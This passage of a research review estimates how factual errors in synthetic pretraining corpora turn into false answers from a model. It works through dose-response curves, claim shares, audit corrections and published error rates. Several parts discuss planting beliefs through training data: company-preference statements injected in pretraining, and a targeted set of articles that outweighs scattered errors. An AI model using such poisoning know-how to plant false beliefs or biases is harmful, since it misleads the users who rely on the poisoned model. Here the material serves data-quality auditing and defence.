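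Instruction tuning removed most of the effect. The remaining 2 to 3 points equal one or two of the 60 test questions, which could be chance. More of the effect survived in smaller models, with about 40% left at 65 million parameters. These results are for statements written as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Removing the conversational labels makes the text more like an ordinary web comment. Without them, the largest model still shifted by 18 points in pretraining, but after tuning it was 0.3 points below the clean model.

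This result looks better for developers than that of Zhang and colleagues, who could still measure the effect of false comparisons after post-training. Their models were mostly larger and had a different post-training recipe, so the two results may not conflict. Graf and colleagues also tested only preferences between companies, and only by comparing the probabilities of prepared answers.

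## How much false belief should a synthetic corpus with a known error rate be expected to cause?

Developers can't count the false statements in a web crawl, but they can estimate the error rate of a synthetic corpus by checking samples, often against the documents used to generate it. If they find that 5% of its factual statements are wrong, a model trained on it could answer anywhere from close to zero to nearly 10% of questions wrongly, depending on which facts the errors affect and what else the model is trained on.

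### From an error rate to a rate of false answers

A proposition here means one fact with one correct answer, such as the atomic number of gold. The estimate takes five steps:

1. Measure the error rate per claim. Split a sample of documents into single factual claims and check each one.
2. Find out how the errors fall on propositions. For each proposition i, count the synthetic statements about it (nᵢ) and work out what fraction of them are false (eᵢ).
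3. Count the true statements about the same proposition in the rest of the training text (tᵢ), and calculate the claim share, sᵢ.
4. Apply a dose-response curve, f(s). This is the probability that a model trained at claim share s gives the false answer, minus the same probability for a matched control.
5. Weight each proposition by the fraction of users' questions that are about it (wᵢ), and add up the results.

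The expected rate of false answers that the corpus causes, B, is then

B = Σ wᵢ f(sᵢ), where sᵢ = eᵢnᵢ / (nᵢ + tᵢ).

For example, suppose 20 synthetic documents give the atomic number of gold, one of them wrongly, and 180 web pages give it correctly. Then n is 20, e is 0.05 and t is 180, so s is 1/200, or 0.5%.

The formula assumes that all false statements about a proposition give the same wrong answer, that the rest of the training text is correct, and that every statement counts equally. The last assumption is the weakest, because recent text affects a model much more than earlier text in continued pretraining.

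### A million propositions and a 5% error rate

Take a corpus that states each of one million propositions 20 times, with no other training text. It contains 20 million statements, and one million of them (5%) are false. Users ask about every proposition equally often. The errors could fall in two very different ways:

- **Case A:** every proposition is false in one of its 20 statements, so every claim share is 5%.
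- **Case B:** 50,000 propositions are false in all 20 statements, and the other 950,000 are always true.

An audit that draws statements at random would find a 5% error rate in both cases. The table shows the rate of false answers under four possible dose-response curves:

| Dose-response curve | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption starts only above a share of one half, and is then complete | 0% | 5% |
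| Adoption is 0.6 times the share | 3% | 3% |
| Frequency matching, sampled at a temperature of 0.7 | 1.5% | 5% |
| Adoption rises fast at first (20% at a share of 5%) and ends at 60% | 20% | 3% |

With the second curve, each proposition in case A has a 3% chance of a false answer (0.6 × 0.05). In case B, the model gives the false answer for 60% of the 50,000 always-false propositions, or 30,000 in a million, which is also 3%. The results match because the second curve is a straight line through zero, so only the average share of false claims matters. Scattered errors cause fewer false answers than concentrated ones if the curve starts flat, and more if it starts steeply.

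The worst pattern for a model that adopts only majority claims lies between the two cases. If each affected proposition has 11 false statements out of 20, one million false statements would give a false majority to about 91,000 propositions, or 9.1% of the total. In general, if a model adopts a false claim only when its share of the statements exceeds θ, the fraction of propositions it gets wrong can't exceed the average error rate divided by θ. With a 5% error rate and a threshold of one half, the limit is 10%.

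An audit can tell the two cases apart if reviewers who find a false statement also look up the other statements about the same proposition. These would all be true in case A and all false in case B. If 30% were false, the results would fit a mixture in which about 14,000 propositions are always wrong and the remaining errors are scattered. The estimate for a threshold of one half would then be 1.4%.

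### What the measured curves say about low shares

The factor of 0.6 roughly matches the rates of false answers that Churina and colleagues measured when they overwrote known facts. Extending the line down to 5% is a guess, because they tested nothing below 10%.

These results are also hard to use as a curve for individual claims, because Churina and colleagues define their ratio as the false fraction of all the new passages, which fits two designs. At a 10% ratio, either 10% of the passages about every fact were false, as in case A, or all the passages about roughly five of the 52 facts were false, as in case B. Their remark that a "majority-clean average" hid some "poisoned questions" at that ratio fits the second design better.

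If the errors were concentrated in this way, the straight line would give no information about low claim shares. A model that adopts 60% of the always-false facts would answer falsely 6% of the time when a tenth of the facts are false and 30% of the time when half are, close to the measured rates, whatever the shape of f between 0 and 1. The average preference scores somewhat support this reading. The score was −7.3 when everything was false and about +3.5 at the 10% ratio, so a simple mixture of corrupted and clean facts predicts −1.3 at 50% and −6.1 at 90%. The measured scores were −1.5 and −4.5. Frequency matching within each fact predicts 0 and −2.2, which is further off at both ratios. But the mixture's prediction is also clearly off at 90%, so the scores don't settle the question.

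Tian and Rizoiu avoid this ambiguity in their runs on capitals by setting the number of false statements for each country. At a claim share of 18%, the smallest model's average preference for the false capital, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeded that of the truthful controls by 0.07 to 0.17, or roughly 0.4 to 0.9 times the claim share. The model's top-ranked answer, however, changed mainly at much higher shares.

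The right curve for predicting false answers from the corpus's error rate therefore depends partly on how the software picks answers. A nearly straight line suits answers sampled at a temperature of 1, and a threshold near one half suits greedy decoding.

### Adding true web text

Most developers mix synthetic text with web text, which contradicts some errors far more often than others. Take two always-false propositions from case B, one about a common fact that the web text states correctly 2,000 times and one about a rare fact that it states five times:

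| | Common fact | Rare fact |
|---|---|---|
| False synthetic statements | 20 | 20 |
| True statements in web text | 2,000 | 5 |
| Claim share | 1% | 80% |
| False answers, threshold of one half | 0% | 100% |
| False answers, 0.6 times the share | 0.6% | 48% |

The web text nearly cancels the error about the common fact and hardly touches the one about the rare fact.

Suppose that 200,000 of the corpus's million propositions are common and 800,000 are rare, and that the generator is equally likely to get either kind wrong. The always-false propositions then include 10,000 common facts and 40,000 rare ones. With a threshold of one half, the model adopts false beliefs about 4% of all propositions, compared with 5% without the web text. If adoption is instead 0.6 times the share, the model adopts false beliefs about 1.9%, compared with 3% without the web text.

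The weights change the result more than the choice between the threshold and the straight line does. If 80% of users' questions are about common facts, 1% of answers are false with the threshold and 0.5% with the straight line. For a specialist tool that receives only questions about rare facts, the figures are 5% and 2.4%. The same corpus can therefore be good enough for a general chatbot and poor for an assistant on rare diseases.

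These figures probably understate the harm, since generators are likely to make more mistakes on rare subjects, which models know less about. They also depend on the synthetic and web text being mixed together. If the developer trains on the synthetic corpus last, the 2,000 older statements will protect the common fact less than the 1% share suggests.

### Error rates in published synthetic corpora

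Researchers have measured errors in a few synthetic corpora, using different units:

| Text | What they checked | Share with an error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New documents modelled on real ones, smaller run | 10,000 documents | 15.1% | 14.4–15.8% |
| New documents modelled on real ones, larger run | 10,000 documents | 8.7% | 8.1–9.3% |
| Real web text, for comparison | 10,000 documents | 1.8% | 1.5–2.1% |
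| Text about entities in source documents | about 70 checkable sentences | 5.6% | 1.4–11.1% |
| Question-and-answer data for an advice model | 40 answers | 27.5% | 16–43% |

The first three rows come from *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025). In this method, a model with 3 billion parameters learns to write a new document related to a real one, and developers add its output to the pretraining text. The smaller run used 10 billion tokens of real text and the larger used 50 billion. A language model judged whether each sampled document contained a verifiable factual error. The intervals in these rows account only for sample size, not for the judge's mistakes.

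*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives more detail on the same experiment. About a third of the synthetic documents contained nothing the judge could classify as true or false. Among the rest, 23% had an error in the smaller run and 13% in the larger one. The fourth row also comes from this work. It uses a sample of 150 sentences, but 53% expressed opinions, so the error rate is based on about four false sentences.

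The highest figure, in the last row, comes from *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) and counts only answers with a clearly false or fabricated claim. Including likely errors, such as a wrong accreditation body, raises the rate to 40%, with an interval of 26–55%. A single language model judged the answers, nobody checked its verdicts by hand, and the researchers call the rate indicative.

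The formula takes an error rate per claim, so a rate per document or answer has to be converted first. If a document or answer makes k claims and each is wrong independently with probability e, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ. At ten claims each, the 15.1% and 8.7% rates for documents correspond to about 1.6% and 0.9% of claims, and the 27.5% rate for answers corresponds to about 3.2%. If errors cluster in the same documents or answers, the rate per claim is higher.

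A corpus with a 0.9% error rate per claim should cause false answers to between 0% and 0.9% of questions in cases like A and B, if adoption requires a majority and the model trains on no other text. The upper limit for the worst pattern is 1.8%. These figures assume that users ask about each proposition equally often.

#### How reliable the checks are

Rephrased text is the easiest kind of synthetic text to check because each document has an original. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) splits both versions into single claims. Precision is the share of the new note's claims that the original supports, and recall is the share of the original's claims that the new note supports. Low precision suggests invented claims, and low recall suggests omissions. But an unsupported claim can still be true, and a faithful rephrasing can repeat an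 error in the original.

Textbook-style corpora often have no source document to compare them with. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a model such as Mistral-7B wrote textbook chapters and tutorials from keywords sampled from Common Crawl. The prompts asked for clear explanations and the researchers aimed for factual accuracy, but an auditor would have to check such text against outside references to measure how accurate it is.

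Checkers also make mistakes, which matters most when errors are rare. Suppose that 5% of claims are false, and that a checker flags 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. It would flag 14% of all claims, nearly three times the real error rate. If m is the share of claims flagged, h the share of false claims that the checker catches and a its false-alarm rate, the corrected error rate is

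e = (m − a) / (h − a).

In this example, that is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%.

Judging whether a document supports a claim with 90% accuracy is hard. In *MiniCheck* (2024), three researchers made this judgment for 80 synthetic document-claim pairs, then agreed on a final verdict for each. Individually, they matched the final verdict 85% of the time on one half of the pairs and 88% on the other. The automatic labels matched it 80% and 78% of the time. An auditor should therefore test a checker on claims with known answers before trusting a low error rate measured with it.

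The judge found errors in only 1.8% of real web documents, so it wrongly flagged at most 1.8% of them. Unless it wrongly flags synthetic documents much more often, most of the 15.1% and 8.7% of synthetic documents it flagged do contain errors.

#### Why a model's own errors don't reveal the corpus error rate

One shortcut is to train a model on the corpus and count its mistakes. *It's All Training* (2026) does this for SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that models wrote from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The researchers asked each trained model what it knew about 500 subjects from these articles, then used another language model to split the replies into claims and compare them with the source articles.

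For the two largest models, the article supported 42% and 46% of the facts, contradicted 11% and 10%, and did not settle the rest. About 21% and 18% of the settled facts were therefore false. These rates combine errors in the corpus with facts the models failed to learn, so they aren't estimates of the corpus error rate.

The same models were less accurate on subjects missing from the training text. On 600 other Wikipedia articles that the corpus didn't cover, the largest model declined to answer about 67% of the time. When it did answer, 62% of the checkable facts were right, compared with 82% for subjects in the corpus. The extra errors didn't require false training text about these subjects.

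### Why a little targeted text can outweigh many scattered mistakes

A synthetic corpus of 100 billion tokens with a 5% error rate contains about 5 billion false tokens. That is 5,000 times as much false text as the lowest dose (0.001%) in the medical study by Alber and colleagues. The errors can still have less effect on what a model believes about any one claim, because they are scattered across many claims.

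Suppose each statement in the synthetic corpus is 20 tokens long. The corpus then contains 5 billion statements, of which 250 million are false. If the statements cover 10 million propositions evenly, each proposition has 475 true statements and 25 false ones. If the false ones are spread evenly over ten different wrong answers, each wrong answer appears two or three times, and the true answer is about 190 times as common as any of them.

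Suppose the 2,000 articles in a targeted set all make the same claim about an obscure subject, and only 100 other documents contradict it. The claim share is then 95%. This example simplifies the medical study, whose articles probably made many different claims.

The comfort in this comparison depends on errors varying and on facts being stated often. It fails in at least two situations.

#### When the generator repeats a mistake

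A language model that has learned a misconception tends to repeat it whenever the subject comes up. Asking it for 20 documents on the subject therefore produces 20 versions of the same error. Their varied wording can make the falsehood look well supported, even though they add no independent evidence.

Methods that expand a small set of sources are more likely to repeat the same false claim many times. The SYNTH pipeline generates about 100 questions and answers from each source passage. If the generator occasionally misreads a passage, a few answers will be wrong and the rest will correct them. If something in the passage misleads it every time, up to 100 answers will repeat the same false claim, and a fully synthetic corpus may contain little other text that contradicts them.

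An error in the source passage has the same effect. An auditor who checks the answers only against that passage will pass all 100.

A second generator with different training would help if it made different errors from the first. If both models learned the same popular misconception from the web, both would repeat it, so common misconceptions are worth checking separately.

#### When the corpus states a fact only a few times

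If a fact appears only once, a single mistake gives the falsehood a claim share of 100%. Random errors then produce case B without any systematic fault in the generator. The table shows how many of a million propositions would have a false majority if 5% of statements were wrong independently and all wrong statements about a proposition agreed:

| Statements about each proposition | Propositions with mostly false statements |
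|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 |
| 3 | about 7,250 |
| 5 | about 1,160 |
| 20 | almost none |

Generating three statements about each fact instead of one cuts the expected number of false beliefs by a factor of about seven, but only if the errors are independent. A model may also fail to learn a statement that appears only once, whether it is true or false. For very rare facts, f should therefore depend on the number of exposures as well as the claim share.

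A calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match how often things really occur, will get some facts wrong even when its training text contains no errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves this for arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other knowledge, such as a stranger's birthday. The number of these facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many similar facts the text has missed, so a calibrated model must give some probability to facts it has never seen. It can't tell which of these are true, so it will make some up.

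They show that a calibrated model should invent facts at a rate close to the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, roughly a fifth of the birthdays the model writes should be invented. B excludes these errors because it counts only the false answers that false training text causes. A tester who skips the matched control would attribute both kinds to errors in the corpus.

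### Training runs with a set error rate

Several experiments have set the error rate in advance, although most fine-tuned finished models on questions and answers.

Luo, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models on five sets of questions with 30%, 50% or 70% noisy answers. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *RobustFT*, mainly aimed to develop a way to clean such data, but their results for ordinary fine-tuning also trace a dose-response curve. The table gives the average loss in accuracy across the five tests for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with the model before fine-tuning:

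| Noisy answers in training | Average loss | 0.6 times the noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.2 points | 18 points |
| 50% | 20.0 points | 30 points |
| 70% | 32.8 points | 42 points |

The loss is below the straight line at every noise level, and the gap is proportionally largest at 30%. Results varied a lot between tests. On biomedical questions, accuracy fell only from 72.0% to 66.4% at 30% noise, but to 36.7% at 50%. On a financial test, the model scored 75.5% before fine-tuning and 79.7% after fine-tuning with 30% noise, presumably because it had learned the task.

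That improvement reveals a weakness in the comparison, which lacks a model fine-tuned on clean answers. If clean fine-tuning would have raised every score by five points, the losses from noise would be 9.2, 25.0 and 37.8 points. These losses are still below the line, and the curve is still flatter at the start than at the end. The test questions also differ from the training questions, so the results show how errors damage a skill, not whether the model adopted particular false answers.

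Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in each of four areas (coding, finance, health and law), with 10% to 90% of the examples correct. In finance, health and law, performance rose sharply between 10% and 25% correct data and then levelled off, which would mean most of the damage came from very high error rates. They describe the effect of 10–25% incorrect data on performance as dramatic in the abstract but insignificant in the results section. Their comparison model had no fine-tuning, so even a clear drop at 10% incorrect data would not show how much of it the errors caused.

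In one classification experiment, consistent errors reduced accuracy more than twice as much as scattered errors at the same rate. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trained a model to sort text into categories and deliberately changed some of its 2,818 training labels. When 20% of the labels were wrong and scattered over all the other options, accuracy fell by 3.4 points. When the same share were wrong but each went to the option that a clean model was most likely to confuse with the right one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points.

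A simpler classifier based on word counts lost 10.1 points with 20% of these consistent errors and 35.1 points with 40%, so doubling the errors more than tripled the drop. Each result for the main model comes from a single run, and choosing between fixed categories is much easier than recalling facts. The results still point in the same direction as the estimate, because consistent errors bring one wrong answer closer to a majority.

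Results are less reassuring for models trained from scratch. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained a 418-million-parameter model on 1.4 million mathematics problems, half of them with wrong solutions. Even when the errors were scattered, the model gave the wrong solutions a combined probability of nearly 44%. For claims a model has never seen, we therefore can't safely assume that the curve starts flat, as it did in the fine-tuning experiments.

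The corpus with the 15.1% error rate provides a test closer to ordinary pretraining. The researchers trained one model on 200 billion tokens, 75 billion of them synthetic, and a comparison model on 10 billion tokens of real text repeated 20 times. The model trained on synthetic text had an average accuracy 2.3 points higher on six question-answering tests (50.0% against 47.7%) and scored 3.4 points higher on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. In the larger run, which had fewer errors and a smaller share of synthetic text, the average gain was 0.8 points.

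If synthetic and real documents had the same average length, about 7% of the documents the first model read contained a factual error, compared with 1.8% for its comparison model. The extra errors therefore did not cancel the benefit of more varied text, which may have helped the model learn facts it would otherwise have guessed. The experiment doesn't show how much harm the errors did, because the researchers did not train a third model on the same synthetic text with the errors corrected. They also measured average accuracy, which could rise even if the model had adopted a few thousand false claims about rare subjects.
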